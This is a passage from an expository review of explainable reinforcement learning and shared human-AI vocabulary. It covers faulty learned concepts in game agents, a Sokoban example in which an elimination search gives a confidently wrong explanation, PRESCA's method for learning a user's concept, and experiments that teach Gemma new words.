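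Some of the learned concepts were also wrong. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" was sometimes active when the ladder was on another platform. "On the ladder" was biased toward the top platform even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earned such a large reward. Shindo and colleagues say that such errors typically arise when $c$ is too small, and that agents can earn reasonable scores despite them. Someone who reads only the rule "go left if right of the ladder" can't see the error, which appears only on a heat map of where the concept is active.

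Distance from the language model's definition doesn't measure error, either. In Kangaroo, the agents reached more goals as their concepts moved away from that definition, so some drift was an improvement. A better check would use the same grid to compare the learned concept with answers from the person who will read the explanations.

### A wrong answer with high confidence

Sreedharan and colleagues answer "why not" questions with a search that eliminates candidate concepts. The search reports that the vocabulary is too small only when every candidate has failed. If a concept in the vocabulary happens to occur alongside the missing one, the search returns that concept instead.

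In the Sokoban game with a switch, the player can push the box only when the switch is on. Suppose the player has to stand on the switch's cell and press a button to turn it on, and can't reach any box from that cell. The user's vocabulary lacks "switch is on". Its concepts are "player has left the switch cell" (the player has been there and moved away), "player in the top row" and "box on its target".

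The user asks why the agent didn't push the box straight away, and in the simulator this push fails. All three concepts are candidates because they are false in that state. A later push succeeds in the middle row while the box is still short of its target, which eliminates "player in the top row" and "box on its target". But a push can't succeed until the player has pressed the switch and walked away, so "player has left the switch cell" is true in every successful push. The search returns this concept, and the user reads that the push failed because the player had not left the switch cell.

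Suppose the player has left the switch cell in 30% of the sampled states. Starting from a belief of 0.5, the confidence after ten successful pushes is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.3^{10}} = 0.999994$$

No reasonable threshold would hold this answer back, and more successful pushes would only raise the confidence.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the concept accompanies a precondition without a name. Let the starting beliefs be 0.5 that it is a precondition, 0.4 that it is unrelated and 0.1 that it is such a companion. After $n$ successes with the concept present, the belief that it is a precondition becomes

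$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.4\,p^n + 0.1}$$

where $p$ is the share of sampled states with the concept. The middle term shrinks toward zero, but the last one doesn't, so the belief can never rise above $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$. Successful pushes can't separate a real precondition from something that always accompanies it.

The user may discover the error by acting on the answer. If they walk across the switch cell without pressing the button and then push, the push fails again. "Player has left the switch cell" is now true in the failing state, so it is no longer a candidate. The successful pushes rule out the other candidates, so this time the search reports that a word is missing.

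A system could also check the failed pushes, which the elimination search ignores. In a deterministic game, if every named concept has the same value in two sampled states but the push works in one and fails in the other, no rule in the user's words can explain the difference. But this check would raise many irrelevant alarms, for instance whenever a wall behind the box blocked a push and the user had no word for that.

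When a system detects a possible gap in the shared vocabulary, *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* suggests using saliency maps to find the missing word. If the map highlighted the switch, the user might realise that its setting mattered. The paper also recommends that systems which interpret people's instructions always keep some uncertainty about their conclusions.

### Teaching a system the user's word

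After the user has named the missing concept, the system still has to learn which states it covers. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, which does this for preferences instead of explanations. In a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft, an agent has to deliver a ladder to a target. The agent can build one from a plank or repair a broken one from a storage area. The user wants it to stay out of the storage area, but the system doesn't know the concept of a storage area.

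PRESCA learns a new concept by asking the user how it is connected to one it can already recognise. Suppose the new concept is being in the storage area, and the system can already recognise "has a broken ladder". The user explains that the agent must be in the storage area to pick up a broken ladder. The system then lets the agent move at random until "has a broken ladder" changes from false to true, and takes the state just before the change as an example of being in the storage area. If the user were instead shown random states and asked whether the agent was in the storage area, and this were true in one state out of 100, finding 100 positive examples would take about 10,000 questions.

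From these first examples, the agent takes short random walks, because a state a few steps away is probably still in the storage area. The user labels the states along the way. For negative examples, the system shows random states, most of which are outside the area. The system then trains a classifier on the labeled states, gives the agent a large penalty in any state the classifier marks as "in the storage area", and trains the agent again.

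The classifier needed 100 positive and 200 negative examples, and the user answered only 303 questions to provide them, which takes about 25 minutes at five seconds each. When the known concept was further removed, the system first had to learn the concepts in between. For example, it might know only "has a ladder", which can also follow from having planks. It needed 381 labels with one unknown concept in between and 382 with two. The user also had to draw boxes around the relevant part of 15 and 30 images, respectively, which the system used to find similar images. Without the boxes, it needed 527 and 689 labels.

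The retrained agents delivered the ladder on all ten maps without entering the storage area, while an ordinary agent always went in. But the user was a program that never made a mistake, and the storage area is an easy concept to learn because it is one connected region. The method also relies on the user being right about causes. If the agent could also pick up broken ladders elsewhere, some of the first examples would be wrong. The system accepts the examples without asking the user when it has only one possible cause listed for a known concept and can recognise that concept exactly.

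PRESCA then adds the new concept to a shared list, so that later users don't have to teach it again. But sharing a concept can create a new mismatch when users define it differently. If one user counts the doorway as part of the storage area and another doesn't, the classifier will use the definition of whoever taught it.

### Whether people need new words

PRESCA extends the system's vocabulary with a word the user already has. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people also have to learn words for machine concepts. They give three main reasons. With a short name, people can easily mention a complex idea and combine it with others, as chess players do with "fork" and "pin". A word that people keep using has to be general enough to apply often but specific enough to be informative. People are also less likely to assume they already know what a new word means. Researchers once called a unit in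 a language model the "sentiment neuron" because it correlated with whether a text was positive or negative. With a new name, they might more easily remember that the unit may differ from human sentiment in ways they have not yet found.

The researchers tested the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the list of numbers that represents this word, so the model behaves as before when the word is absent. In one experiment, they replaced "ensure" with the new word in requests for answers of a certain length. The original model never met the length requirement in these tests, but with the new word it often did.

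These experiments taught the model a human concept, but another tried to capture one of the model's own concepts in a new word. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers, trained a word to produce the kind it scored highly, and then asked for answers that were "extremely" or "extremely not" that word. Gemma gave the first group an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. The word therefore captures something about the model's scoring, but the gap is small, and people still have to read the answers to work out what the word means. One "extremely" answer used effusive language, and one "extremely not" answer was a refusal. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it, and that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness.

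The argument is harder to apply to a game-playing agent that takes no text. AlphaZero can't take a new word as input, so the word could serve only as a label that people attach to a concept vector.

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* argues that communication between people and AI systems should be designed for people's benefit, using symbols they already understand. On this view, the AI system should do most of the translating. Existing symbols work well for everyday scenes, because people largely agree on the words and developers can reuse the same concept detectors in many systems.

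Another argument for using existing words is that a long enough phrase can describe almost anything. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to use repeatedly. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time and couldn't form words like "courthouse".

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* concedes that people's vocabulary may be too small to explain a superhuman system, and proposes that such a system teach them concepts, as tutoring software does. The papers still disagree about how often such teaching will be necessary. People already have words for the switch and the storage area, so the system only has to learn them. But even the best available phrase for AlphaZero's queen retreat to c1 is too vague to guide a player.

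Coining a new word for one of AlphaZero's concepts wouldn't remove the risk of different meanings, because players who learned the word from a few examples might apply it to positions that score low on AlphaZero's vector for that concept.
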